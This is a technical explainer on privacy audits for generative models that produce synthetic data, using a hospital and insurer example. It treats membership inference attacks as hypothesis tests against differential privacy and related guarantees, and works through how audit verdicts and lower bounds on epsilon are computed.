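# Privacy audits as hypothesis tests: defining acceptable membership-inference risk for generative models

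## Membership inference and the two tests inside a privacy audit

A privacy audit is a statistical test of how much a trained model, or the data it produces, reveals about the people whose records it was trained on. The generative models considered here learn the patterns in a real dataset and produce synthetic records that follow them. Hospitals and statistical agencies value synthetic records because they can often share them when law or ethics would prevent them from sharing the originals. But a model can overfit, learning quirks of individual training records along with the general patterns, and an outsider who studies the output can then sometimes tell whose records those were. In an audit, the organisation runs this attack itself before release and tests whether the attack's success is compatible with a risk limit it stated beforehand.

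### The hospital and the insurer

Suppose a hospital trains a generative model on the records of its cancer patients and publishes a synthetic dataset from it. An insurance company holds a record of an applicant's age, postcode and some test results, but does not know whether she has had cancer. If it can work out from the synthetic data that the model was trained on her record, it learns that she has, even though no row of the published table is about her. *Synth-MIA* (Ward, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a software library for attacking synthetic tables, uses this case as its example of a realistic attacker. *A consensus privacy metrics framework for synthetic data* (Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues, 2025) lists several real releases of this kind, including the Simulacrum cancer data from Public Health England and synthetic COVID-19 records from Britain's Clinical Practice Research Datalink.

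Membership reveals the diagnosis here because everyone in the training data has cancer and most insurance applicants do not. Pilgram and colleagues give the example of a dataset of people with HIV. An attacker who picks targets from a group already known to be HIV-positive learns nothing about their status from membership, while one who picks from all the young people in a city learns a great deal. If the hospital had trained on all its patients, the insurer would learn only that the applicant had been a patient there. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, a 2025 study of models trained on health records, notes that membership can reveal details such as where someone received care, but adds that detecting membership is not by itself a privacy risk.

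In *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) conclude that these attacks are weak under realistic conditions, partly because a target can usually deny being in the training data. Other people share her attributes, and the attack may have confused her with one of them. Their review covers classifiers, not generative models, and they accept that revealing someone's membership in an addiction-treatment dataset, for example, can violate privacy on its own. The risk in the cancer hospital example therefore depends largely on how reliably the insurer can infer membership.

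### What the attacker can see

A record that the hospital used in training is a member, and a comparable record that it did not use is a non-member. A membership inference attack is any procedure that guesses, from what the hospital releases, whether a given record is a member. *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning* (Hu, Salcic and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea to genomics, where Homer and colleagues used published statistics about a set of genomes to infer that a particular genome was in it. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) applied the idea to machine learning, with hospital discharge records among its test data.

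How well an attack works depends on what the attacker has to work with:

- The synthetic dataset alone. The insurer can measure how close the applicant's record lies to its nearest synthetic neighbour, on the theory that an overfitted model produces synthetic patients unusually close to its real ones.
- The synthetic dataset plus reference records, meaning real records from the same population that the hospital did not train on. These help to separate a record that has close synthetic neighbours because it is ordinary from one that has them because the model copied it. The insurer might use its own files. Public records, social media and earlier data breaches are other sources, according to *Generative clinical time series models trained on moderate amounts of patient data* (2026).
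- Query access to the model. The attacker submits inputs and reads the outputs, which may include the probabilities that the model assigns. Shokri and colleagues worked with this much.
- The model's weights, the learned numbers that determine everything it does. An attacker with the weights can inspect the internal computation on any record.

Papers call these levels "no-box", "black-box", "shadow-box" and "white-box", but Ward and colleagues warn that authors use the names inconsistently, so it is safer to state what the attacker has. They argue that audits of synthetic tables should concentrate on the first two levels, since a hospital can keep its model private. That seems right for a hospital that publishes only a table. If it also publishes the model, an audit limited to those levels would understate what an attacker can do. The 2025 MIDST competition included both white-box and black-box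 attackers. *Finding Connections* (2026) describes it as the main empirical study of attacks on synthetic data with several linked tables.

### Scoring an attack

Most attacks give each record a score and label it a member if the score passes a threshold. To find out how good the labels are, someone has to know the truth. The insurer does not, but the hospital does, so it can try the attack on records whose membership it knows. Here are invented results for 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, with a strict threshold:

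| | Labelled member | Labelled non-member | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |
| Non-members | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that the attack labels as members, here 40 in 1,000, or 4%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that it labels as members, here 10 in 1,000, or 1%. A looser threshold raises both rates. If it flags 300 members and 220 non-members, for example, the TPR is 30% and the FPR is 22%. Plotting TPR against FPR for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that the attack ranks a randomly chosen member as more member-like than a randomly chosen non-member, as *DIME* (2026), a paper on attacking image generators, explains. Blind guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect attack gives 1.

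Average accuracy is the more familiar measure, but it is misleading. With equal numbers of members and non-members, the loose threshold labels 54% of records correctly and the strict one 51.5%. Yet 40 of the 50 people whom the strict threshold flags are members (80%), compared with 300 of 520 for the loose one (58%). An insurer that wants to act on a particular applicant's record would therefore much prefer the strict threshold.

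In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) criticized most earlier work on these grounds. They compare two hypothetical attacks. One identifies a known 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else, while the other is right 50.05% of the time on each user. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first can do anyone real harm. In their tests, a simple attack on an image classifier, which labels a record a member when the model's error on it is low, reached 60% accuracy. But it was right only 48% of the time on the 1% of images it rated most likely to be members, and at an FPR of 0.1% it found no members. AUC has the same weakness, because it averages over thresholds that no sensible attacker would use. For example, *ImpMIA* (2025) reports two attacks with an AUC of about 0.81, one of which fails at low FPR.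 Researchers therefore prefer to report the TPR at a low fixed FPR, often 1% or 0.1%.

Even at a low FPR, most positive results can be false when members are rare. Suppose that 100 of the insurer's next 1,000 applicants are members, the 10% share that Jebreel and colleagues use in their review. The strict threshold would flag about 4 members and 9 of the 900 non-members, so more than two-thirds of the applicants flagged would be non-members.

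Measured results on synthetic tables closely resemble the invented ones. Across 48 datasets and nine kinds of generator, Ward and colleagues used the best-scoring of their attacks each time. Average AUC ranged from only 0.54 to 0.59, but at an FPR of 1%, average TPR ranged from about 4% to 7%. They also found that between 2% and 5% of members scored above every non-member, and they describe those members as perfectly detectable, which is too strong a claim. Their smallest dataset had 500 rows, which left only 50 non-members for comparison, and with so few, about one member in 51 will score above all of them by luck alone. Picking the best of several attacks raises that figure further. Some of the leakage may well be real, but the percentages alone don't show how much, so an auditor needs a statistical test.

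### Null hypotheses and errors

A statistical test rejects a claim, called the null hypothesis, if the data would be too surprising were the claim true. For example, we might reject the claim that a coin is fair if it lands heads 60 or more times in 100 tosses. A fair coin does this about 3% of the time, and rejecting a true null hypothesis is called a type I error. Failing to reject a false one is a type II error, and the power of a test is the probability of avoiding a type II error. Power depends on how far the claim is from the truth. The 60-heads rule detects a coin that lands heads 65% of the time in about seven cases out of eight, but a coin that lands heads 55% of the time in fewer than one in five. A coin that passes may therefore still be biased, though more tosses would give the test more power.

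The confidence level limits only the type I error rate. A test at 95% confidence, a common choice in privacy audits, rejects a true null hypothesis at most 5% of the time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, 2025) notes that an auditor can require 99.999% for critical applications. With the same data, a stricter confidence level reduces the test's power.

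### Differential privacy

The claim that an audit tests is usually some form of differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how far any one person's record can influence a result. It applies to the mechanism, meaning the whole randomised procedure that leads from the training data to the released model or dataset. A mechanism M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for every set S of possible outputs,

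Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Let D be the hospital's data with the applicant's record and D′ the same data without it. Let S be the set of synthetic datasets that would lead the insurer to label her a member. Under the inequality, including her record can multiply the chance of that outcome by at most e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. With ε = 0 and δ = 0, her record makes no difference. With ε = 1, the multiplier is about 2.7. If the insurer would wrongly label her a member 1% of the time when her record is absent, it can correctly label her a member at most about 2.7% of the time when her record is included. With ε = 5, the multiplier is 148, which rules out almost nothing at this false positive rate. The guarantee holds for every S, so it covers every attack, including those not yet invented, and further processing of the output cannot weaken it.

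The definition limits the ROC curve of any attack. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026) writes the limit as TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ, at every FPR. An attack whose true rates exceed this limit proves the claimed ε and δ false. The invented attack in the table, with a TPR of 4% at an FPR of 1%, appears to exceed the limit for ε = 1, but those rates come from only 50 flagged records. If the true FPR were 1.5%, the limit would be 4.1%, and getting ten false positives instead of the expected fifteen would not be very surprising. The table therefore casts doubt on the hospital's claim but does not refute it.

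### The attacker's test and the auditor's test

A privacy audit involves two hypothesis tests that are easy to confuse because they share a vocabulary. The attacker tests a claim about one record, and the auditor uses many of the attacker's guesses as data to test a claim about the mechanism.

| | Attacker's test | Auditor's test |
|---|---|---|
| Null hypothesis | This record was not a member | The mechanism satisfies the stated bound |
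| Data | The release, plus anything else the attacker holds | Many guesses, together with the true answers |
| Type I error | Labelling a non-member as a member (rate: FPR) | Rejecting a mechanism that satisfies the bound |
| Type II error | Missing a member (rate: 1 − TPR) | Accepting a mechanism that violates the bound |
| Power | TPR | Probability of rejecting a mechanism that violates the bound |

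The left-hand column follows *Privacy Auditing Synthetic Data Release through Local Likelihood Attacks* (Ward, Wang and Cheng, 2025), where the null hypothesis is that the record is a fresh draw from the population. A 5% error rate in this column means that the attacker labels one non-member in twenty as a member, while the same rate in the right-hand column means that one sound mechanism in twenty fails its audit.

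The two tests can also give very different results on the same release. Suppose the hospital tosses a coin to decide whether to include each of 10,000 records, and an attack then guesses 55% of them correctly. The attack is almost useless to the insurer when it considers a single applicant. But a mechanism that leaked nothing would produce about 5,000 correct guesses, with a standard deviation of 50. The auditor has 5,500, and can reject the claim of no leakage beyond reasonable doubt. Conversely, an insurer may have excellent grounds for one particular accusation, but one correct guess is weak evidence that the mechanism leaks, because a coin toss would be correct half the time.

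### The game and the evaluation

An audit accordingly has two steps, which Ward and colleagues set out in *Synth-MIA* as a game and an evaluation.

In the game, the hospital trains the model, generates the synthetic data, and then tosses a coin to decide whether to pick a member or a non-member as the test record. It gives the attack this record along with whatever the assumed attacker would hold, and the attack returns a guess. The hospital repeats this for many records and stores each guess with the true answer. Some audits let the attack abstain. In *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues, 2026), a guess can be 1 for member, −1 for non-member or 0 for no opinion. The hospital knows far more than the insurer would, so it has to keep that extra knowledge from the attack. Even routine data preparation can leak it, so the *Synth-MIA* software sets its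 encodings from the synthetic or reference records and never from the training file.

The evaluation takes the guesses, the true answers and a privacy hypothesis, which is the auditor's null hypothesis, and accepts or rejects that hypothesis. The hypothesis may be an (ε, δ) bound or a more detailed trade-off function, which sets the lowest miss rate allowed to an attacker at each FPR. The audit's accuracy level describes how often the evaluation accepts a mechanism that deserves to pass. As with the coin, an accept verdict means that the guesses were not surprising enough to reject the claim. The mechanism may be sound, or the attack may have been weak or the records too few.

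## The privacy hypothesis: what an audit tests

The auditor's null hypothesis must be a claim that data could contradict, but many claims organisations make about synthetic data are too vague to test. Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung (2026), in *Position*, report that vendors routinely describe their output as "anonymous by construction", which gives an auditor nothing to measure. They also screened papers from three large machine learning conferences and found that at one of them, ICML 2025, only a small minority of papers using synthetic data included a formal guarantee or an attack to support their remarks about privacy.

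### A claim about a mechanism

*Auditing f-Differential Privacy in One Run* (Mahloujifar, Melis and Chaudhuri, 2024) uses the term "privacy hypothesis" for a mathematical claim about an algorithm, usually a limit on how much its output can change when its input changes slightly. One of the paper's examples is the claim that stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network in many small steps, satisfies a stated notion of privacy at particular settings. Because the settings are part of the claim, if the hospital doubles the number of training steps, it has a new mechanism and needs a new audit.

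The hospital's hypothesis therefore covers the whole route from patient records to published table, including data cleaning and any filtering of the output. It should also state what it means for two datasets to differ in one record, which is easy to leave out. Annamalai and colleagues explain that some definitions add or remove a record, while others replace one. A replacement amounts to a removal and an addition, so a mechanism with ε = 1 for additions and removals may have an ε as high as 2 for replacements.

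The other detail is which data count as the input. Suppose the hospital takes an open language model, trains it further on patient records and samples from the result. *Phantoms and Disclosures* (Amin, Das and colleagues, 2026) notes that the web data used to train the original model may already have included a patient's name. A hypothesis about only the hospital's own training step does not limit exposure from that earlier training.

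In an appendix to *Synth-MIA*, Ward and colleagues adapt the idea to generators of synthetic tables. Their privacy hypothesis comes from a family of constraints "defining acceptable membership inference risks", expressed through an attack's TPR and FPR. They say a generator satisfies the hypothesis if the observed risk stays below the bound. Under that wording, a hospital could make its hypothesis true by choosing a weak attack. The definition works better if the bound applies to the true error rates of every possible attack, with the observed rates serving as evidence about them.

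### From differential privacy to a limit on attacks

The limit that differential privacy puts on an attack's TPR follows from the definition in one step. As before, D and D′ are the hospital's data with and without the applicant's record, and S is the set of published tables that would lead the attack to label her a member. The attack's FPR for this record is then Pr[M(D′) ∈ S], and its TPR is Pr[M(D) ∈ S]. Substituting both into the definition gives

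TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ.

The two rates are probabilities for a single record, taken over the randomness in training and generation. If the inequality holds for each record, it also holds for the averages over many records that an auditor measures.

There is a mirror image. The definition still applies if D and D′ trade places, and it applies to the tables outside S, the ones that lead the attack to label her a non-member. This gives 1 − FPR ≤ e^ε · (1 − TPR) + δ, or equivalently

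TPR ≤ 1 − e^(−ε) · (1 − δ − FPR).

With ε = 1 and δ = 0, the original inequality gives the earlier limit of about 2.7% at an FPR of 1%. At an FPR of 50%, it allows a TPR of 136%, which is no limit, but the mirror image still limits the TPR to 82%. The mirror image also limits how well an attacker can rule people out. For example, an insurer might want to be sure that an applicant is not in the cancer data. If its attack wrongly rules out only 1% of members, it can correctly rule out at most 2.7% of non-members.

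Wasserman and Zhou (2008), in *A Statistical Framework for Differential Privacy*, proved the basic result for δ = 0. They considered mechanisms that take a database and release a sanitised one, which is close to what the hospital does. Their attacker knows the mechanism and the population distribution, and tests whether a particular entry in the database has one value or another. They showed that a test with a false alarm rate of γ has power at most γ · e^ε. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) later used this formula to interpret the privacy protections of the 2020 US census, and tabulated the greatest power an attacker could have at each ε.

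Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, extended the result to any δ and proved the converse. A mechanism therefore satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if and only if both inequalities hold for every pair of neighbouring datasets and every set S. So if a mechanism violates the definition, some attack has error rates that break one of the inequalities, but the auditor still has to find that attack and the right pair of datasets to try it on.

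### Curves in place of two numbers

An ε and a δ together limit the attacker's error rates with two straight lines. Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, replaced the lines with a curve. For any two probability distributions, their trade-off function gives the lowest miss rate (1 − TPR) that any test can achieve at each FPR. A mechanism is f-differentially private, or f-DP, if for all neighbouring datasets this lowest miss rate is at least f(FPR). An admissible f is continuous and convex, never rises, and never exceeds 1 − FPR, the miss rate of blind guessing. The (ε, δ) guarantee is the special case

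f(x) = max{0, 1 − δ − e^ε · x, e^(−ε) · (1 − δ − x)},

where x is the FPR and the last two terms are the two inequalities above, rewritten as miss rates.

Dong and colleagues give special attention to Gaussian curves. Imagine an attacker who sees a single number and must decide whether it came from a normal distribution with mean 0 or one with mean μ, both with standard deviation 1. The resulting curve is

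f(x) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − x) − μ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. To keep the FPR at 1%, the attacker has to set the cutoff at 2.33. If μ = 1, a number from the other distribution exceeds 2.33 about 9.2% of the time, so the highest possible TPR is 9.2%.

This curve describes real mechanisms exactly. If the hospital publishes its patients' average cholesterol level plus normally distributed noise, it gets the Gaussian curve for μ by setting the noise's standard deviation to the largest change one patient could make to the average, divided by μ. Dong and colleagues also proved that when many private steps run one after another, each revealing very little, the combined curve approaches a Gaussian one, so the Gaussian curve is a natural hypothesis for a model trained by adding noise at each of thousands of steps. They regard μ = 0.5 as reasonably private,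 μ = 1 as borderline and μ = 3 as basically non-private, because at μ = 3 the attacker can keep both error rates down to 7%.

Here are the highest TPRs that two such hypotheses allow:

| FPR | ε = 1, δ = 0 | Gaussian, μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 9.2% |
| 10% | 27% | 39% |
| 30% | 74% | 68% |
| 50% | 82% | 84% |

A Gaussian curve is equivalent to an infinite collection of (ε, δ) guarantees. The curve for μ = 1 includes, for instance, ε = 1 with δ = 0.127 and ε = 3 with δ = 0.0015. Each guarantee holds, but at most FPRs it allows a higher TPR than the curve does. At an FPR of 1%, the pair with ε = 3 would allow a TPR of 20%, more than double the curve's limit of 9.2%. To recover that limit, an auditor would need the pair with ε of about 1.83 and δ of about 0.03, which would be too permissive at other FPRs. This is one reason Mahloujifar and colleagues prefer to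 test a whole curve at once.

### Curves that cross

One curve is more private than another if it is at least as high at every FPR. Dong and colleagues justify this ordering with a theorem from the statistician David Blackwell. The theorem shows that one curve is at least as high as another at every FPR if and only if someone with the less private output could degrade it into the more private one without going back to the data. That person can therefore do anything that someone with the more private output could do.

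The ordering leaves many pairs of hypotheses unranked, including the pair in the table. The ε = 1 hypothesis is stricter at low false positive rates, but the Gaussian one is stricter at rates between about 21% and 42%. Kaissis, Kolek and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Calibration Point*, say that crossing curves are the norm. They show two versions of noisy training that both satisfy ε = 4 with δ = 0.08 but differ at other points. An engineer can switch from one version to another without noticing, because using more of the data at each training step to fill the available memory, and adding noise to compensate, can keep the reported ε and δ unchanged while weakening the protection against attacks that reconstruct records.

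Kaissis and colleagues propose ranking such mechanisms by regret. For each prior probability that a record is a member, they calculate the attacker's lowest achievable overall error rate under each mechanism. A mechanism's regret is the most that choosing it over another could lower this error rate. For the two curves in the table, the regret is about 4.0 percentage points for ε = 1 and 3.4 for the Gaussian curve. The Gaussian curve therefore ranks slightly better, even though it gives an attacker with an FPR of 1% more than three times as many true positives. This is because regret measures absolute changes in overall error, which an attacker who makes few but confident accusations hardly affects. A hospital worried about such an attacker would do better to compare curves at a low FPR. It should choose that FPR before seeing any results, since Kaissis and colleagues warn that people could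 otherwise pick the one that best supports their conclusion.

Papers also differ in the direction they order privacy guarantees. In the f-DP convention, f is a miss rate, so a higher curve means more privacy, and the strongest hypothesis in an ordered family is the maximum. Ward and colleagues instead write f as the highest TPR, so a lower curve means more privacy. Yet they still define the strongest accepted hypothesis as a maximum, which, taken literally, would be the most permissive one. Annamalai and colleagues order guarantees so that a larger one is weaker, as with ε. Subtracting a TPR curve from 1 removes the confusion by converting it to a miss-rate curve.

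### The 0.01 rule

Ward and colleagues illustrate a privacy hypothesis with what they call a toy example. The hypothesis is that a generator should not produce records too similar to its training records. The auditor rejects it if any synthetic record lies within a Euclidean distance of 0.01 of a training record. This test produces both false positives and false negatives, though it resembles many people's first idea of a privacy check.

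A generator that draws ages, postcodes and test results from public statistics, without using a hospital's records, cannot leak membership and satisfies every differential privacy bound. But if the hospital publishes enough of the generated rows, one will eventually match a patient by chance, and a rule that treats any match as a leak will fail the generator. Amin and colleagues call such coincidences phantom disclosures, and they are common. In one set of synthetic financial text, 271 of 763 matches to people's names, numbers and other identifiers were phantoms. For instance, a model that has learned a common area code will sometimes produce the phone number of someone who was not in its training data.

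A generator that copies every patient's record and adds 0.02 to one column passes the similarity test if no two patients are nearly identical. Yet an insurer that knew about the change could identify every member. Zhao and colleagues cite several less contrived failures, in which synthetic data stayed within acceptable limits on similarity but membership inference still succeeded. The threshold also has no fixed meaning, since a distance of 0.01 is large if the hospital has scaled ages to run from 0 to 1 and tiny if it has left them in years.

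The rule applies to one output, but a privacy hypothesis concerns how the output depends on the input. Rewording the rule as "the generator produces a near-copy in at most 5% of runs" would make it a claim about the mechanism, but not about membership. Comparing training records with other records from the same population comes closer to testing membership. According to *ReMIA* (2026), practitioners who use distance to the closest record suspect leakage when training records are closer to the output in significantly more than half of comparisons. Distance then serves as an attack on the generator, and the hypothesis is that the attack does no better than chance.

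### Zero learning

The strictest possible hypothesis is ε = 0 with δ = 0, which Amin and colleagues call zero learning. It requires every attack's TPR to equal its FPR. This is a valid claim about a mechanism, but almost no useful generator satisfies it. If changing one record never affects the output probabilities, the hospital could replace its entire dataset, one record at a time, without affecting them. Its synthetic cancer table would then have the same distribution whether or not the patients had cancer.

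The hospital therefore knows before the audit that the hypothesis of zero learning is false. If the audit accepts the hypothesis, it has only failed to find the evidence against it. Rejection can also mean very little, because the earlier attack that guessed 55% of records correctly is enough to reject zero learning, even though an ε of just 0.2 would allow that much accuracy.

Amin and colleagues offer a partial answer. They count rare details, such as an email address that belongs to one person, and test whether those in the synthetic data come disproportionately from the training records. A generator that learns only broad patterns may show no such excess, so a rejection is a useful warning that the synthetic data probably contains details specific to the training records. They also propose a claim that a working generator could satisfy, which they call DP-bounded learning and define as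 differential privacy with an ε above zero.

### One trained model or the procedure behind it

When a hospital publishes a table from one trained model, its patients may reasonably ask about that model rather than others the same procedure might have produced. *Epsilon* (Negoescu, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) proposes a measure for this, Epsilon\*, which treats the trained model and its training data as fixed. The only randomness is in drawing a record, either from the training data or from the wider population. The test takes an error below a chosen threshold to suggest that the record was in the training data. Epsilon\* is the smallest ε consistent with the resulting error rates at every threshold tried. For example, if δ = 0, an attack with a TPR of 4% and an FPR of 1% gives an Epsilon\* of at least log 4, or about 1.39.

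Epsilon\* differs most clearly from differential privacy when training has no randomness, as in some methods of building decision trees. Suppose that including one patient's record changes the finished model slightly. Training then produces that exact model with probability 1 if her record is included and 0 if it is not, which violates differential privacy at every finite ε unless δ = 1. An attacker who knew all the other records could retrain the model both ways and see which version the hospital released. Epsilon\* might still be low, because it measures only what an attacker can learn from the model's errors, which might be almost nothing.

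Negoescu and colleagues prove that any lower bound their method yields for the mechanism's ε is at most the logarithm of the average of e^Epsilon\* across the models the mechanism might produce. Suppose 99 models in 100 have an Epsilon\* of 0 and the other has an Epsilon\* of 6. An auditor who measures one model will usually find 0, even though the theorem allows a lower bound of up to about 1.6 for the mechanism's ε.

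In tests on more than 500 classifiers, Epsilon\* was always lower than the ε used in private training. This could reflect a weak attack as much as good protection, since the researchers considered only thresholds on the model's error. If the hospital plans a single release and can rule out stronger attackers, a claim about one model may be enough. A hospital that retrains every year needs a claim about the training procedure, because last year's Epsilon\* is weak evidence about next year's model.

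### The average patient or every patient

Epsilon\* is also an average over members, so it can look good even when a few people are badly exposed. Claims about mechanisms can have the same problem. *Gaussian Membership Inference Privacy* (Leemann, Pawelczyk and Kasneci, 2023) defines f-membership inference privacy (f-MIP), which uses the same kind of curve as f-DP but applies it to a record drawn at random from the population. The attacker may set a different threshold for each record, and the curve limits how low the average miss rate can be at each average FPR. Under f-DP, the curve must hold for every record and every dataset, including datasets an attacker has constructed.

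Leemann and colleagues argue that differential privacy is often too demanding because it covers absurd cases, such as distinguishing an empty dataset from one that contains a single bizarre record. Nobody is likely to plant such a record in a hospital where only trusted staff can add records. Relaxing the requirement also preserves accuracy. In one experiment, they retrained the last layer of an image classifier without adding noise, and by their analysis it met a Gaussian f-MIP bound of μ = 0.86. Ordinary training without noise generally has no useful differential privacy guarantee.

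Averaging can hide the exposure of unusual patients. Suppose that a generator completely exposes one in 1,000 patients, perhaps those with very rare cancers, and reveals nothing about anyone else. At an FPR of 1%, the attacker's average TPR is only about 1.1%, far below the 9.2% that f-MIP with μ = 1 allows. Leemann and colleagues say they limit the entire curve, including very low false positive rates, to protect the most vulnerable people. In principle, this limit catches the attack, but only at an FPR below about 2 in 100,000, so an auditor would need hundreds of thousands of non-members to detect the violation. Under f-DP, the hypothesis is false if even one patient is fully exposed.

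Leemann and colleagues prove that f-DP implies f-MIP with the same curve, so an attack that refutes the average claim (f-MIP) also refutes the claim for every record (f-DP). But evidence that the average patient is safe does not show that patients with rare records are safe. Zhao and colleagues note that generators tend to expose rare and atypical records disproportionately, so these patients are also the most at risk. A cancer hospital should therefore state its hypothesis for every record and make sure that the audit attacks the unusual ones.

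## How an attack's guesses become a verdict

After stating its hypothesis, the hospital needs a rule for accepting or rejecting it based on the attack's right and wrong guesses. Auditors use two main designs. In the first, they train the model many times and attack a single record. In the second, they train it once and attack many records, which takes far less computation but requires a more sophisticated statistical argument.

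### Many training runs

The many-run audit follows the definition of differential privacy almost literally. Xiang, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission*, describe the standard recipe, which for the hospital would go roughly like this:

1. Choose one record, such as the insurance applicant's, and fix the attack, including its threshold.
2. Train the generator 1,000 times with the record and 1,000 times without it, using fresh randomness each time, and produce a synthetic table from each run.
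3. Run the attack on all 2,000 tables and count the true and false positives.
4. Put a confidence interval around the TPR and another around the FPR.
5. Convert the ends of those intervals that are kindest to the generator into a lower bound on ε.

Suppose the attack flags the record in 40 of the 1,000 tables made with it and 10 of the 1,000 made without it. The observed TPR is 4% and the observed FPR is 1%, but either could differ from the true rate by chance. Auditors usually account for this with Clopper-Pearson intervals, which exclude any rate that would make a count as extreme as the observed one too unlikely. If the true FPR were above 1.83%, ten or fewer false positives would occur less than 2.5% of the time, so the interval stops at 1.83%. By the same reasoning, the interval for the TPR starts at 2.87%. Each limit has at most a 2.5% chance of being wrong, so both hold with at least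 95% confidence.

The inequality TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ then rearranges to

ε ≥ ln((TPR_low − δ) / FPR_high).

With δ = 0, this gives ln(2.87 / 1.83), or about 0.45. The auditor also calculates ε from the mirror-image inequality, which gives 0.01 here, and keeps the larger value. The audit therefore rejects a claim of ε = 0.4 but not ε = 1, even though the observed ratio of four to one corresponds to an ε of 1.39.

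More runs narrow the intervals. With 10,000 runs of each kind and the same observed rates, the lower bound rises to 1.09, and the audit rejects ε = 1. Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2026) point out in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* that with the right pair of datasets and the best attack, enough runs bring the bound as close to the true ε as the auditor likes. But if the hospital's generator takes an hour to train, 2,000 runs take 83 days on one machine, and the 20,000 runs above take more than two years.

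### One training run

*Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) replaces the repeated training with repeated coin tosses. The hospital picks a set of canaries, tosses a fair coin for each, and trains the model once on its other data plus the canaries whose coins came up heads. The attack then scores every canary. It guesses "included" for the highest scores and "excluded" for the lowest, and it can abstain on those in between. The auditor needs only the number of guesses made and the number that were correct.

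Differential privacy limits how often a guess can be correct. Take δ = 0 for now. Before the attacker sees the output, the odds that a given canary was included are even. The output can be at most e^ε times as probable with the canary as without it, so by Bayes' rule the odds afterwards are at most e^ε to 1. A guess is therefore correct with probability at most

e^ε / (1 + e^ε).

If training is ε-differentially private and each record is equally likely to be included or left out, an attacker's guess about whether a record was included has at most a 50% chance of being correct for ε = 0, 73% for ε = 1 and 98% for ε = 4. If the guesses were independent, the auditor could treat them as tosses of a coin with that bias and test whether the attacker guessed correctly more often than chance would plausibly allow.

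### Why dependence is a problem

The guesses are not independent, because they all concern the same trained model. A generator might expose its entire training set in one run out of 50 and reveal nothing in the others. Guesses about its canaries would then be right 51% of the time on average. A hundred independent guesses with that accuracy would almost never all be right, but with this generator they would all be right in one run out of 50. Together, the hundred guesses provide little more information than a single observation of whether the run exposed the training set.

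According to Steinke and colleagues, earlier researchers had also attacked many records per run to save time, but had to assume independence. Auditors can safely avoid this assumption by treating all 100 canaries as one large change to the data. Differential privacy still limits the effect of such a change, but the multiplier grows from e^ε to e^(100ε). Even with ε = 0.1, the multiplier is about 22,000, which rules out almost nothing.

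The solution from Steinke and colleagues relies on the coins being independent. It treats the coins as if they were revealed to the attacker one at a time, after the output is public. However the earlier coins fell, the next one was fair before the output was released, and its canary could change the probability of that output by a factor of at most e^ε. The next guess is therefore correct with probability at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε), whether or not the earlier guesses were correct. So even if the guesses depend on one another, the total number of correct guesses is no more likely to reach any given score than a binomial count with that success rate.

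When δ = 0, no general test based on this count could be stricter, because randomised response reaches the limit exactly. This mechanism publishes each coin's true result with probability e^ε / (1 + e^ε) and the opposite result otherwise.

When δ is above zero, dependence can still make high scores more likely than the binomial probability implies. The generator that fails once in 50 runs satisfies differential privacy with ε = 0 and δ = 0.02, but it sometimes gives the attacker a perfect score. Steinke and colleagues therefore add a correction to the binomial probability. The correction is at most 2mδ, where m is the number of canaries, and is often much smaller.

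### Seventy-five correct guesses out of 100

Suppose the hospital's attack makes 100 guesses and gets 75 right. For each hypothesis, the auditor calculates the probability of at least 75 successes in 100 trials at the highest success rate the hypothesis allows, and rejects if it is 5% or less. With δ = 0, the results are as follows:

| Hypothesis | Highest success rate | Chance of 75 or more correct | Verdict |
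|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0 | 50.0% | 0.00003% | Reject |
| ε = 0.5 | 62.2% | 0.48% | Reject |
| ε = 1 | 73.1% | 38% | Accept |

To turn these verdicts into a lower bound on ε, the auditor finds the success rate that gives a 5% chance of 75 or more correct guesses, which is 66.87%. Solving e^ε / (1 + e^ε) = 0.6687 gives ε = ln(0.6687 / 0.3313), or 0.702. The audit has shown, at 95% confidence, that ε is at least 0.70.

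If an attacker were right 75% of the time in the long run, ε would be at least ln 3, or about 1.10. The difference between 1.10 and 0.70 is the allowance for luck, and it shrinks as the number of guesses grows. With 750 correct guesses out of 1,000, the lower bound is 0.98, and with 7,500 out of 10,000, it is 1.06.

### The most an audit can show

Even a perfect attack proves only so much. If all r guesses are correct, the borderline success rate is the one whose r-th power is 5%. Here are the resulting bounds for δ = 0:

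| Correct guesses | Lower bound on ε |
|---|---|
| 10 out of 10 | 1.05 |
| 100 out of 100 | 3.49 |
| 1,000 out of 1,000 | 5.81 |
| 10,000 out of 10,000 | 8.11 |

Each tenfold increase in guesses adds only about 2.3 to the bound. If the hospital claims ε = 4 and tests 100 canaries, it cannot fail the audit, even if the published table lists every patient by name. Many-run audits have a similar ceiling. An attack that makes no errors in 1,000 runs with the record and 1,000 without it gives a bound of about 5.6.

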